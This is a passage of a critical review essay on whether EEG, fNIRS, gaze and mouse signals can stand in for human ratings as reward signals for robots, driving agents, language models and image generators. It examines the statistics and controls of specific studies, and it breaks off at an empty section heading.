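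Their simulated arm had to pick up a red can and carry it to a marked spot without hitting a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle or a piece of bread. They compared three rewards. The sparse reward depended only on success and collisions. The dense reward also depended on how closely the arm followed an ideal path, which a programmer had to define in advance. The third combined the sparse reward with the brain-derived one. In the last third of training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts with the combined reward, 54% with the dense reward and none with the sparse reward alone. The researchers call the combined and dense results comparable, which is generous given the 15-point gap, although results varied widely between runs.

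The EEG came from a public dataset of twelve people who had watched a real robot make mistakes. None of them saw the simulated arm. The software replayed their recordings to the decoder during training, and the paper does not explain how it paired an old recording with a new move. If it played an error recording whenever the arm did something bad, some rule was already identifying the bad moves, and the EEG only added noise to that rule. If it played the recordings regardless of what the arm did, the reward carried no information about the arm's behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, a master's thesis on the same experiment, does not explain the pairing either.

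Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used the same recordings with another obstacle task and a slightly different formula:

total reward = task reward + α × (0.5 − p)

A reading of p = 0.5 now leaves the reward unchanged, while a reading of p = 0.9 with α = 0.3 lowers it by 0.12. With the sparse reward alone, the arm succeeded 22% of the time. Adding the brain-derived reward raised the success rate to 33%, 30% and 37% at α = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, but the rate fell to 26% at α = 0.4 and 14% at α = 0.5. The researchers suggest that weighting the brain-derived reward heavily amplifies the noise in the EEG and makes the arm too cautious.

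That explanation is plausible, but the earlier experiment found the opposite, with the best results at the highest weight tried, 0.7. The best weight evidently depends on the task and the formula, so a developer would have to search for it each time. The spread around each success rate was also larger than the rate itself. Kim and colleagues conclude that moderate weights reduced collisions, but compared with the sparse reward, the average number of collisions was higher at α = 0.1 and 0.2 and only slightly lower at 0.3.

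An easy control would be to shuffle the EEG recordings so that they no longer matched the arm's behaviour. If the arm still learned just as well, the gain would have come from something other than the brain signal. Neither paper reports such a test.

Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues also tested the full feedback loop only in simulation. They recorded the brain activity of people playing a version of the game Snake, who believed they were steering by imagining movements of the left or right hand. In fact the snake followed a set path, with a 5% chance of a wrong turn at each decision. A learning algorithm later tried to work out from the recordings which hand each player had imagined moving. The researchers checked its answers against the set path and rewarded the correct ones, simulating a perfect ErrP detector. The game was too fast for most of the 21 players whose data they analysed, and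 the players' imagined movements did not provide a usable control signal.

### Slower signals: fNIRS

Researchers at Tufts University have tried fNIRS, which tolerates movement better than EEG, but its signal lags brain activity by seconds. Santaniello and colleagues recorded 25 people while they watched or controlled agents in three settings: a robot arm that moves a block, and the games Lunar Lander and Flappy Bird. In the watching conditions, the agent performed well until a random moment, then badly for the rest of the attempt. In Lunar Lander, landing outside the flags counted as suboptimal and crashing counted as worst-case.

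This design suits a slow signal like the blood response because the label "suboptimal" or "worst-case" applies to every action after the failure begins. The decoder only has to recognise a stretch of bad play, not link a response to a single action.

The researchers measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of the decoder's detections that are correct with the share of actual cases that it finds. A score of 1 is perfect. The figures below for new people are averages over six combinations of setting and task.

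| | Two levels of performance | Three levels |
|---|---|---|
| Model for one person, tested on that person | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Model for a group, tested on the same group | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Model for a group, tested on a new person | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| The same, after tuning on the new person | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Chance | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The decoders did no better than guessing on a new person. Santaniello and colleagues then tuned them with a fifth of that person's data and report that scores improved by 17% for two levels and 41% for three, relative to very low starting scores. The scores for the six combinations imply a gain nearer 13% for two levels, and the tuned decoder is still only slightly better than chance.

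Boredom may have weakened the signal, since volunteers described watching the lander and the bird as boring. A deeper problem is that the labels record how well the agent played, measured against near-optimal policies, and not what the volunteer thought of it. Someone who has never played Lunar Lander may not notice that a descent has gone wrong until the lander crashes. When volunteers controlled the game themselves, the decoder may also have responded to the strain of playing badly, which is not a judgment of an agent.

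Researchers can avoid this problem by asking people what they noticed. In *Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency* (2026), volunteers watched an agent move through a maze, and the EEG decoder learned from the errors they reported perceiving. These labels are closer to what a developer would want from a human judge.

In July 2026 the Tufts group used its recordings of 21 people to train a simulated robot arm, in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*. The researchers compared several ways of using the decoded signal.

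Adjusting the estimated long-run value of an action worked best. To do this, the software added the typical value for the performance level the decoder detected, scaled by the decoder's confidence. Using the signal to decide which steps to practise more often gave a modest improvement. Adjusting the reward made almost no difference, which counts against the idea of a brain-derived reward.

The signal helped most when the arm received the recorded data at the start of training. Once the arm succeeded in 20% of attempts, the signal brought no improvement. To check that the gains came from the decoder, the researchers flipped some of its outputs at random, and performance fell towards the baseline as they flipped more.

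That test shows that the decoder's output contained useful information, but not that the information had to come from a brain. The researchers had trained the decoder to reproduce performance labels they already had for every step, and could have given those labels directly to the robot. They didn't compare the method with a robot that learns from the labels alone, which would probably do better because it would receive the same information without the decoder's errors. The researchers acknowledge that the labels may not match the participants' judgments, and that they have yet to compare the method with other forms of human feedback.

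### A driving agent trained on predicted responses

The 2026 driving study by Zhuang and colleagues, accepted at the computer-vision conference CVPR, has the most thorough set of comparisons in this area. Its volunteers were driving, rather than judging an agent as in the ErrP experiments, and the researchers measured their brain responses when the car ahead braked. The reward is therefore based on situations on the road rather than the agent's decisions.

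The researchers recruited 32 people and analysed data from 20. They excluded the other 12 because the virtual-reality headset made them sick or they were not engaged enough in the driving. The volunteers had to follow a lead car closely and were told that another car was close behind them. The lead car braked at random intervals of four to seven seconds. In control sessions, software worked the pedals and the volunteer only steered.

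The P300-like response to braking was much larger when the volunteers had to brake themselves, which the researchers take as a sign of mental effort. Drivers whose response peaked later also tended to brake later (p = 0.04), but the reward depends on the strength of the response, not its timing.

Zhuang and colleagues chose a threshold of 1.7 microvolts to separate strong responses from weak ones, partly because it split the trials evenly. The network that predicted the response from images of the road was right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A standard image classifier reached 81%, but ran at about a third of the speed. According to their supplement, they divided the trials into training and test sets at random and not by person, so the 82% doesn't measure how well the network would predict a new driver's responses.

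The prediction could subtract up to 1 point per step from the agent's reward, compared with 100 points for a collision and 1 for standing still. Because this penalty applies at every step, it adds up. With the discount the researchers used, the agent loses up to 18 points in total if the predicted chance of a strong response stays at 90% throughout a scene. The following-distance term favoured staying one to two seconds behind the lead car.

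The researchers tested the agent in a simulated town where it had not trained. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by 0.6 for each collision, so an agent that completes half the route and collides once scores 30. The table gives the average score and the spread for each method.

| Training method | Emergency braking | Left turn across traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Driving reward only | 16 ± 19 | 45 ± 19 |
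| Driving reward with a safety constraint on collisions | 35 ± 34 | 32 ± 22 |
| Human driving mixed into the agent's practice | 44 ± 29 | 31 ± 30 |
| Starting from a copy of human driving | 55 ± 29 | 29 ± 3 |
| RLHF with ratings of video clips | 66 ± 39 | 49 ± 28 |
| Predicted brain response | 79 ± 31 | 57 ± 10 |

The brain-derived reward performed best in both scenarios, but the researchers trained each method only five times, and results varied widely between runs. If the reported spreads are standard deviations over the five runs, the advantage over RLHF in emergency braking is 13 points, with a standard error of about 22. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 39 points in favour of RLHF to 65 points in favour of the brain-derived reward. Detecting a 13-point difference reliably would take more than a hundred runs of each method.

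The advantage over the driving reward alone is 63 points, which is too large to attribute to chance under the same assumption. For the left turn, the advantage is only 12 points, and five runs are too few to establish it. Zhuang and colleagues describe their ERP labels only in terms of a lead car braking, so it is unclear what their network learned from in the left-turn scenario.

The assumption about the spreads may be wrong. For emergency braking, the researchers report that the agent with the brain-derived reward completed 85% of the route on average, with a spread of 43. Five numbers between 0 and 100 that average 85 cannot have a standard deviation above about 40, so either the spread measures something else or the paper contains an error.

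### How strong was the RLHF comparison?

Three people made the ratings for the RLHF baseline by comparing 2,000 pairs of two-second clips of driving agents, which took about ten hours. The EEG came from 20 people, who spent a total of about four hours in the braking sessions where they controlled the pedals. The four hours exclude the control sessions, the time spent fitting the electrodes and the 12 people whose data the researchers could not use.

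The number of hours was therefore not obviously unfair to RLHF, but there were only three raters, and their shared habits could have shaped the reward. The short clips may have been a bigger handicap. The lead car braked every four to seven seconds, so a random two-second clip would often contain no braking. Ten-second clips that included what happened after the lead car braked might have produced a better reward model. The experiment shows that predicted brain responses can compete with one modest set of ratings.

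### Would a plain hazard detector have done as well?

Once training begins, the brain-derived reward is a fixed function of the car's camera image. Its usefulness depends on whether it captures something a programmer would have missed. The obvious alternative is time to collision, the distance to the car ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. The simulator can calculate this exactly, and the researchers already had the agent's network predict it as a side task, but they did not use it as a reward.

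None of the baselines gives the agent much warning of a crash. The safety-constrained agent is penalized for collisions, but the penalty comes too late to serve as a warning. The following-distance term divides the distance by the agent's own speed and leaves out the speed of the car ahead, so the reward is the same whether that car is cruising or has just stopped. Almost any sensible warning might therefore help an agent trained with only these terms, whether or not the warning came from EEG.

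According to the supplement, the network reached 80% accuracy from a single still image, compared with 82% from a sequence. Most of the information it used must therefore be visible in a still image, and the most likely candidate is how large the car ahead looks. If so, the brain data mainly taught the agent to avoid getting close to other cars, a rule that a programmer could have written in one line of code.

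A simple hazard detector would probably recover much of the gain over the plain driving reward, though no one has tried it. Braking data would provide a better test of whether the EEG itself helps. The researchers recorded the drivers' pedal use in the same sessions, so they could train the same network to predict how quickly a driver would brake and use that prediction as the penalty. If the agent drove as well as it did with the EEG-based penalty, the EEG would have added nothing to the pedal data.

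## Can EEG replace ratings for systems that generate text and images?

So far, EEG cannot replace ratings for these systems. EEG has helped a model predict which film-review sentences are positive, but that model was trained on ordinary labels and also had the text of the sentences. EEG recorded while people compared chatbot answers did better than random noise but did not improve on existing reward models. The most striking figures come from a system that redraws an image when EEG suggests the user is dissatisfied, but that system does not train a model.

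EEG is harder to justify here than for robot arms, because a language model can read the same text as an annotator and often predict the annotator's rating. EEG is worth recording only if it improves on that prediction.

### Training GPT-2 on readers' EEG

In *Cognitive Feedback*, Harada and Oseki (2025) tested EEG in place of human annotation for aligning a language model, which they believe is the first such test. They took the EEG from the existing Zurich Cognitive Language Processing Corpus. Twelve people had read about 400 sentences from film reviews while researchers recorded their EEG and eye movements. The eye tracker showed which word each person was looking at, so Harada and Oseki could attach 840 EEG measurements to each word.

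Harada and Oseki first trained a decoder, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, to score sentences using both the text and the EEG measurements. They paired sentences by sentiment label and trained the decoder to score a positive sentence above a neutral or negative one, using the same loss as an ordinary reward model. The decoder then scored sentences left out of its training, and the higher-scoring sentence in each pair counted as the preferred one. Finally, they used these preferences to train GPT-2-large, an old and small language model, by DPO.

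To test the decoder, they split the sentences into ten groups and scored each group with a decoder trained on the other nine. That produced 3,640 test pairs. The table shows how often the decoder ranked the positive sentence higher, for two versions of Llama 3.

| Decoder's input | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 79.3% | 79.1% |
| Text and EEG | 82.9% | 81.6% |
| Text and random noise | 75.4% | 77.4% |

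The noise condition tests whether a decoder improves simply because it has more inputs. Extra inputs alone didn't help, since noise lowered the accuracy of both versions. EEG beat noise by 7.5 percentage points in the first column, but more than half of that gap exists because noise lowered accuracy. Someone deciding whether to buy EEG headsets would compare EEG with text alone, where the gain is 3.6 points for one version and 2.5 for the other.

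A gain of 3.6 points is about 131 more pairs in the right order. But each positive sentence appears in about 26 test pairs, so a decoder could gain that many by improving its scores for as few as five or six sentences. Harada and Oseki mark the gain as statistically significant but don't describe the test. A test that treated the pairs as independent would overstate the evidence.

Random noise also differs from EEG in ways that have little to do with a reader's opinion. The measurements for each word cover the time the reader's eyes rested on it, so they may reflect how long the person looked and which words they skipped. A decoder given text and gaze data, which the Zurich corpus includes, would have tested this. Pairing each sentence with the EEG from a different sentence would be another useful control. There was also no decoder given only EEG, which would have shown how much the recordings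 reveal without the text.

The text-only decoder was probably a weak baseline, because it learned from only about 360 sentences at a time. Harada and Oseki judged GPT-2's finished reviews with a sentiment classifier trained on a large collection of film reviews, but they did not test that classifier on the original 400 sentences. If it scores above 82.9% on them, EEG is unnecessary for this task.

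### Judging sentiment and stating a preference

Even a solid gain over text would not show that EEG can replace labels, because the decoder needed sentiment labels to learn what the EEG meant. To show that EEG reduces the number of labels needed, researchers would have to train a decoder on a small labelled set, then test it on new readers and new kinds of text. The ten-group test held out sentences but not readers, so it doesn't measure how well the decoder would work for new readers.

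Another problem is that the labels recorded whether a sentence was positive about a film, not what anyone preferred. The participants' task was to judge this. A reader can recognise a sentence as praise while thinking that it is badly written and that the film is dreadful. So the EEG contained, at best, traces of a judgment about the text's sentiment.

Harada and Oseki consider the reading task a handicap because participants read single sentences and never compared two. That is fair, but the task also helped, because participants were actively judging the quality that the decoder had to predict. People who read a chatbot's answer to learn something may produce a much less useful signal.

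The EEG also didn't save any work in this case. Twelve people each read 400 sentences in an EEG cap, a total of 4,800 readings, when one person could have labelled the sentences in an afternoon. Harada and Oseki don't explain how they combined the twelve recordings of each sentence. If they averaged them, a single reader would probably give a noisier result.

### The comparison with human feedback

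Only 47 of the sentences had ratings from human annotators, on a five-level scale. Harada and Oseki count 22 positive, 6 neutral and 17 negative sentences among them, which adds up to 45. Pairing each positive sentence with each of the 23 neutral or negative ones gives the 506 pairs they used to compare human feedback with EEG.

The researchers trained three copies of GPT-2 on the same 506 pairs, using the human ratings for one, the EEG decoder's output for another and the text-only decoder's output for the third. GPT-4o then judged which copy wrote the more positive reviews. The copy trained with EEG did about as well as the others or slightly better.

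The abstract accurately describes this performance as comparable to that from explicit human feedback. But GPT-2 also performed comparably when trained on labels from the text-only decoder, so the result gives little reason to credit the EEG. The three sources of labels probably agreed on most pairs, in which case GPT-2 would have learned much the same thing from each.

It is also unclear how the EEG decoder labelled these pairs. Pairing sentences only within the same test group gives the figure of 3,640, but if the rated sentences were spread evenly over the ten groups, only about 50 of the 506 pairs would fall within a single group. For the rest, Harada and Oseki would have had to compare scores from separately trained decoders. The loss they used depends only on differences between scores, so two decoders can give the same sentence quite different scores.

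GPT-2 was already positive more than 70% of the time when given the prompt used in training, and training on more pairs made it steadily more positive. After training, it turned even hostile openings into praise. When the prompt began by asking whether anyone needed a 77-minute film, the trained model answered with an enthusiastic yes. This is a success by the experiment's measure, but few people want reviews that are always positive.

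### EEG from people comparing answers

For the dataset *VLFEEDBACK-EEG*, 21 participants compared pairs of answers, as annotators do for RLHF, which avoids the mismatch between judging sentiment and stating a preference. The recordings contained information about preference, particularly as labeled by humans rather than by an AI. This is encouraging because a decoder that only picked up obvious differences between the answers might have matched both kinds of label equally well.

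The researchers also combined the EEG with existing reward models. Real EEG consistently did better than noise, but the combination did not outperform the reward models alone.

The two results are compatible. EEG may tell a reward model things it already knows, for instance that an answer misdescribes the picture. It may also be too unreliable to help. Suppose a reward model is right about 75% of pairs, an EEG decoder is right about 60%, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, the reward model is right two times out of three:

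(0.75 × 0.40) / (0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.60) ≈ 0.67

If that is all anyone knows about a pair, the best policy is to always ignore the EEG. It could still help with pairs that the reward model scores almost equally, because even weak evidence can change a close decision. Accuracy on those pairs would be more informative than overall accuracy.

The researchers suggest that physiological signals may add information that the reward model lacks. Their comparison with noise supports the claim that EEG contains some information about preference. To show that this information adds to the reward model, they would need to combine the two and beat the reward model alone, perhaps with more participants or a better way of combining them.

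### Redrawing images until the EEG suggests satisfaction

The image interface that Zhang and colleagues published in March 2026 uses EEG for a simpler decision, whether to keep an image or try again. It doesn't change the model's weights, so at most it could replace a user's click during a session.

Ten healthy volunteers with an average age of 21.5 each viewed 130 images and rated them as satisfying or unsatisfying. They rated every image twice, and Zhang and colleagues excluded the trials in which the two ratings differed. The best decoder was right 80.68% of the time on equal numbers of satisfying and unsatisfying images. Decoding would be harder in live use, because people also see images they are unsure about.

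Zhang and colleagues then tried the interface with seven image generators, allowing up to five rewrites of the prompt. For GPT-4o, the share of images that users called satisfactory rose from 64.76% for the first image to 92.38% for the last. These percentages come from what only five people said about the images, not from the decoder. All the figures are consistent with 210 judgments per condition, which could be 42 images per person. An appendix gives a figure of around 70–75% for the strongest generators, which doesn't match the results for either their first or last images.

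The comparison is between one attempt and up to six, so some of the improvement could come from the extra attempts. We can estimate how much by assuming that rewriting the prompt doesn't help and every new image has the same chance of satisfying the user as the first. We also assume that the decoder is right 80.68% of the time about both good and bad images. With GPT-4o, each round would then have a 52% chance of stopping at a satisfying image, a 7% chance of stopping at an unsatisfying one, and a 41% chance of leading to another try. After up to five redraws, 88% of users would end up with an image they liked. The last column of the table gives the same calculation for each generator.

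| Generator | First image | With the EEG interface | Calculated, if rewriting were useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 3% | 28% | 10% |
| Wanx-v1 | 7% | 18% | 19% |
| Wan2.2-t2i-flash | 33% | 65% | 65% |
| Qwen-image-plus | 39% | 80% | 71% |
| Doubao Seedream 3.0 | 55% | 92% | 83% |
| Doubao Seedream 4.0 | 58% | 95% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 65% | 92% | 88% |

For most generators, repeated attempts and a reasonably accurate signal for when to stop would produce most of the improvement. If so, the EEG helped, but any other equally accurate signal would have helped as much.

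But rewriting the prompts must have improved the images from Stable Diffusion XL. If rewriting were useless, even a perfect judge choosing among six unrelated images would find a satisfying one only 18% of the time, and Zhang and colleagues report 28%. If rewriting also improved the other generators' images, the system might have reached similar figures by rewriting every prompt five times and ignoring the EEG.

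Zhang and colleagues argue against this because quality rose steadily from round to round, which they take as evidence that EEG was guiding the improvement. However, the language model that rewrites the prompt receives only the original request, the latest image, the latest prompt and an instruction to fix whatever doesn't match. The EEG only determines whether the model rewrites the prompt again, so quality would rise in the same way if a timer triggered the rewrites.

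Three comparisons would show whether EEG helps. The system could make the same number of rewrites without EEG, stop at random as often as the decoder does, or let the language model decide when the image matches the request. The last would probably be the hardest for EEG to beat, because the language model already has to look for defects in each image.

Timing is also a problem, because the decoder uses the two seconds of EEG that end 0.3 seconds before the person presses a button to give their rating. Zhang and colleagues chose this window to exclude brain activity involved in moving a finger, and they found that accuracy peaked between two seconds and one second before the press. This precaution makes sense, but it means that the software needs the button press to select the window, and a user who can press a button can use it to reject the image. The live system is described only as recording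 EEG while the user looks at the image. Starting the window when the image appears would be a better test.

*MindPilot*, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, has a similar loop but a different purpose. It uses EEG to refine images so that they steer the viewer's brain activity, whether or not the viewer likes them.

### Users who cannot speak or move

Zhang and colleagues designed their interface for people with speech or motor impairments, such as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually takes away control of the muscles. Many people with ALS know exactly what they want but have great difficulty expressing it. Helping them is a much better reason to use EEG than saving annotators a click. EEG can be useful to someone who can't click even if it is less accurate than clicking, as long as it works better than their other ways of communicating.

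Software cannot yet reliably turn open-ended thoughts into text using EEG, but a simple yes or no is enough to steer a language model that can infer what might be wrong with an image. At the reported accuracy, the system would reject about one in five images that the user liked, but this would do fairly little harm because it could save the rejected images for the user to return to.

However, none of the ten volunteers had such an impairment, and the method still depends on movement. The button presses set the recording window and supplied the labels that the decoder learned from. A user who cannot press a button would need another way to label the first hundred images, or a decoder trained on other people. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy is still limited when the decoder has no calibration data from the user.

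Some people who have lost speech and hand movement can still direct their eyes. For them, the natural comparison for EEG is an eye tracker with two boxes on the screen, one to keep the image and one to redraw it. EEG would matter most to people who cannot use an eye tracker, and the next study should include them.

### Gaze and mouse movements

The most closely related work is on reward models that use eye movements. *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) introduced GazeReward, which gives a reward model extra information about reading, such as the total time spent on each word. The best version raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 65.5% to 71.5% on one set of chatbot conversations and from 53.3% to 62.4% on another. Harada and Oseki based their decoder's design on GazeReward.

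The gaze data for those conversations came from a separate model, which was trained on older recordings of people reading and predicted gaze from the text. The predictions therefore can't contain anything about how a particular person reacted to a particular answer. They may have helped because they reflect general patterns in which words readers linger on, or the extra inputs may have helped for some other reason. The main experiments compared the reward model with and without the predicted gaze but did not try random numbers in its place.

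*Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, November 2026) improved the method by spreading each word's predicted reading time over the neighbouring words. Readers take in some text on both sides of the word they are looking at, reaching about four times as far to the right as to the left. The change raised average accuracy over six runs from 69.2%, for the earlier gaze model, to 74.8%. Because both models use gaze, the increase doesn't measure what gaze adds to a text-only model.

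The smoothing seems to matter more than its resemblance to human reading. Accuracy was 71.5% when Lee and colleagues fixed the spread at the human ratio of four to one, and 74.2%, close to the best result, when they let the model learn a spread that was equal on both sides.

Real recordings are rarer. The *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025) contains the eye movements of 24 people as they read and evaluated chatbot answers. In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026), 30 people each chose between two AI-generated images 60 times. In the last second before a decision, their gaze drifted towards the image they were about to choose. The last place they looked was enough to predict the choice 76% of the time. Predictions that used only other gaze features, such as viewing time, were right 68% of the time. Unlike Harada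 and Oseki, the researchers tested their models on people whose data they had not used in training.

This drift could mislead EEG studies in which people compare two things side by side. Eye movements contaminate EEG, so a decoder that seems to detect a preference from brain activity could be detecting which way the eyes turned.

Papadopoulos and colleagues already knew which image each person preferred, so they gained nothing by predicting the choice. Their result on confidence may be more useful. People who were unsure switched between the images more often, and the number of switches distinguished confident choices from uncertain ones with 66% accuracy, compared with 58% for response time and 55% for always guessing "uncertain". The number of switches could be used for the confidence weighting Donoso proposes, although the participants had also reported their confidence with a single extra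 keypress.

Mouse movements are even cheaper to record. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), Chang, Gomez and colleagues recorded mouse movements and webcam gaze from 59 online workers as they questioned chatbots and compared the answers. Models that used only the text predicted the workers' preferences correctly about 55% of the time. Adding mouse and gaze features raised this to 64%. However, the researchers selected the 50 most useful features using all of their data, including the pairs they later tested on, which tends to inflate accuracy. Without that selection, accuracy was 61%.

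Mouse data was more useful than gaze data from the webcam. Leaving out gaze lowered accuracy from 64% to 63%, while leaving out the mouse lowered it to 61%. Chang and colleagues think this is partly because people have to move the mouse into a long answer to scroll through it.

They then used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models with a variant of DPO, and had GPT-4.1 mini score the answers from 1 to 10. Training on preferences predicted without gaze raised the average score by 0.35 points, compared with 0.19 when gaze was included and 0.12 with text alone. Training on the workers' own stated preferences raised it by 0.11.

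The comparison doesn't show that mouse movements are a better guide to what people want than their own answers. Each preference predicted from mouse movements had a confidence level, and the training method gave more weight to the confident ones. The stated preferences were unweighted and went through a different version of DPO. The model that predicted preferences from mouse movements had also learned to do so from the workers' stated preferences, so it still depended on the ratings it appeared to outperform.

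## How accurately can approval be read from the brain?

The best results come from the error-related potential (ErrP), the EEG response to noticing a mistake. Software trained on a person's earlier recordings and given the time of each possible mistake can tell mistakes from correct actions with a balanced accuracy of almost 90%. This falls to about 80% when the software must find the mistakes in a continuous recording. One general-purpose detector reached 63% to 73% on several datasets without adapting to the people in them. Approval of a chatbot's answer is probably harder to detect than the reaction to a machine's obvious mistake, and researchers have barely begun to measure it.

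Many published accuracies in this field are also too high, because the tests let decoders succeed without reading the mental state in question.

### Why single readings are unreliable

An ErrP is only a few microvolts (millionths of a volt), usually smaller than the brain's other activity. In *How large an effect would we have seen?*, Adeika and Osuagwu (2026) added artificial changes of known size to real EEG to test how faint a signal decoders can detect. A simple statistical model detected a change of 0.54 microvolts in rhythms between 8 and 30 cycles a second, while EEGNet, a small neural network popular with EEG researchers, missed changes of up to 4.31 microvolts. A decoder may therefore find no sign of a preference even when the EEG contains one.

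Muscles in the face and scalp produce much stronger signals than the brain does. In one dataset that Adeika and Osuagwu examined, people said one of four Spanish words aloud. A decoder identified the word 74% of the time from two electrodes near the lips, but only 42% of the time from 128 electrodes on the scalp. Researchers often test a decoder on spoken words before trying it on imagined speech, but in this dataset the test mostly showed that the decoder could read muscle signals.

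A decoder of approval could likewise learn to detect smiles and frowns. These might be a useful signal, but a webcam would detect them more cheaply. Muscle activity may also have affected Harada and Oseki's experiment with film reviews. *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (Jo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists the eight frequency bands behind the EEG measurements in that corpus, two of which lie entirely above 30 cycles a second. Adeika and Osuagwu cite recordings of temporarily paralysed people as evidence that muscles produce most of the scalp signal above 20 cycles a second. Tiny eye movements can also produce signals that resemble fast brain rhythms.

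Decoders are more accurate when they are given the time of a possible error. In *EEG error-related potentials encode magnitude of errors and individual perceptual thresholds* (2023), Iwane, Sobolewski and colleagues asked 16 people to steer a cursor with a joystick. In 30% of trials, the software suddenly rotated the cursor's direction of travel. In the third session, about a month after the second, a decoder trained on the first two sessions reached a balanced accuracy of 89% when it was given the times when a rotation might have occurred, and 81% when it had to monitor the EEG continuously.

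The decoder also missed many small errors. In the second session, with the timing known, it detected 94% of 60-degree rotations but only 62% of 20-degree ones. In continuous use, it detected 72% and 35%. On average, people were sure they had noticed a rotation at about 12 degrees, so they could usually see a 20-degree one. A slightly misleading sentence in a chatbot's answer may be more like the small rotation than the large one. However, the decoder's estimated probability of an error rose with the size of the rotation, up to about 30 degrees. This supports using graded rewards, at least for errors that differ in size along a single scale.

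### Drift and lost recordings

EEG signals change from day to day as electrode position, skin contact and alertness vary. *IntEr-HRI Competition*, by Chari, Kueper and colleagues, describes a contest to detect errors made by a motorised arm brace. The three best teams averaged about 90% when they checked their software on recordings. In the live round, without fresh calibration, two of the three detected no errors and the winner averaged just under 80%. In one volunteer, the winner's software found 12 of the 20 errors and raised two false alarms.

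Chari and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy mainly to weak signals and changes between sessions. But Iwane and colleagues' decoder kept working for weeks when it was given the timing, so much of the drop may have come from having to detect errors in a continuous stream.

Drift is probably a bigger problem when the signal of interest is weaker than an ErrP. In *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026), Zhang, Bao and colleagues had people silently recall the same sentences on different days. A person's recordings from the same day were more alike than those from different days. Whether the person was recalling the same sentence made only a small difference to how alike the recordings were.

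Accuracy figures also leave out people whose recordings are unusable. Xavier Fidêncio, Grün and colleagues (2025) recruited 30 people for the experiment with the game Snake in *Hybrid brain-computer interface using error-related potential and reinforcement learning*, and excluded nine, eight because of contaminated EEG and one for moving too much. A company collecting feedback from the public would have to pay for those sessions too, and its model would learn nothing from the excluded people.

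### Decoders for new people

Calibrating a decoder for each annotator takes time and requires the labeling that brain data is supposed to save. A decoder that worked on anyone without calibration would be far more useful. The detector that reached 63% to 73% comes from Xavier Fidêncio's doctoral thesis, *Machine learning-based strategies for detection and application of neurobiological error-related reinforcement signals*. It was trained on simulated people, without further training on real ones.

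The 2025 EEG Foundation Challenge, a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, was the largest public test of whether EEG models generalise to new people. Its dataset contains recordings from more than 3,000 people aged 5 to 21 (Aristimunha, Truong and colleagues, 2025, *EEG Foundation Challenge*). None of the people in the test set were in the training data. One task was to predict how quickly a person responded on each trial, and the other was to predict scores from a mental-health questionnaire that parents had filled in.

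The 2025 NeurIPS EEG competition's *Rules* define an entry's score as its typical error divided by the standard deviation of the true values. Predicting the average every time gives a score of 1, and lower is better. According to the 2025 NeurIPS EEG competition's *Leaderboard*, there were 1,183 entrants. The best score for response times was 0.887 and the best for mental health was 0.978. Squaring a score gives the share of the variation that the predictions failed to explain:

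1 − 0.887² ≈ 0.21

1 − 0.978² ≈ 0.04

The winners therefore explained about 21% of the variation in response times and 4% of the variation in the mental-health scores. Even the 4% may be too high, because the organisers forgot to shuffle the test samples for that task and some teams exploited the fact that neighbouring samples probably came from the same person.

Neither task involved approval, so we can't infer from the results how well a decoder of approval would do. But even with thousands of recordings and more than a thousand entrants, the EEG models did not work well on people they hadn't been trained on. *EEG-FM-Compass* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 13 datasets to compare 12 models pretrained on large EEG collections. Larger pretrained models did not reliably generalise better, and small models trained from scratch for one task remained competitive.

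### How tests overstate accuracy

Researchers train a decoder on some recordings and test it on others. If the two sets share something besides the mental state of interest, the decoder can score well by recognising that instead. This problem is called leakage, and EEG is especially prone to it. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) explains that trials recorded close together share slow drifts in the signal and the same background brain state.

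In *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024) cut EEG recordings into two-second pieces and trained a network to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from people with milder memory complaints. When pieces from the same person could appear in both the training and test sets, the network learned to recognise individuals and was right 99.8% of the time. On new people it was right 53% of the time, no better than guessing. Only 17 of the 63 published studies of EEG and illness that Brookshire and colleagues reviewed had clearly avoided putting the same person in both sets.

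A decoder of approval can't use that exact shortcut, because each person likes some answers and dislikes others. The researchers' second example, detecting seizures, is a closer comparison, since each patient's recordings included periods with and without a seizure. Accuracy at detecting seizures fell from 79% to 65% on new people.

Leakage can also occur within one person's data. *CoupleFlow* (2026) examines decoders that identify which of two voices a listener is attending to. Putting neighbouring stretches of the same trial in both the training and test sets raised accuracy by 17 to 32 percentage points. The effect was smaller in *fNIRSAtlas* (2026), a comparison covering 23 fNIRS tasks, where average accuracy fell only from 59.9% to 58.6% when the researchers kept consecutive trials together instead of shuffling them. Readers have no standard correction to apply to a published figure,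 so researchers have to repeat the test with a better split.

Some experiments have a flaw that a better split of the data may not fix. In a block design, participants see all the examples of one category, then all the examples of the next. Because the recorded signal drifts over time, a decoder can then tell the categories apart by when each recording took place. One well-known study reported identifying which of 40 kinds of object people were looking at with 83% accuracy. Critics repeated the experiment with the categories mixed at random, and the method failed. The original team replied in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020) that drift contributed very little to its result, and that the critics' long sessions without breaks had weakened the brain responses. An experiment on approval should not show all the good answers first,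 and showing good and bad answers in random order with regular breaks would answer both objections.

### Movement before a button press

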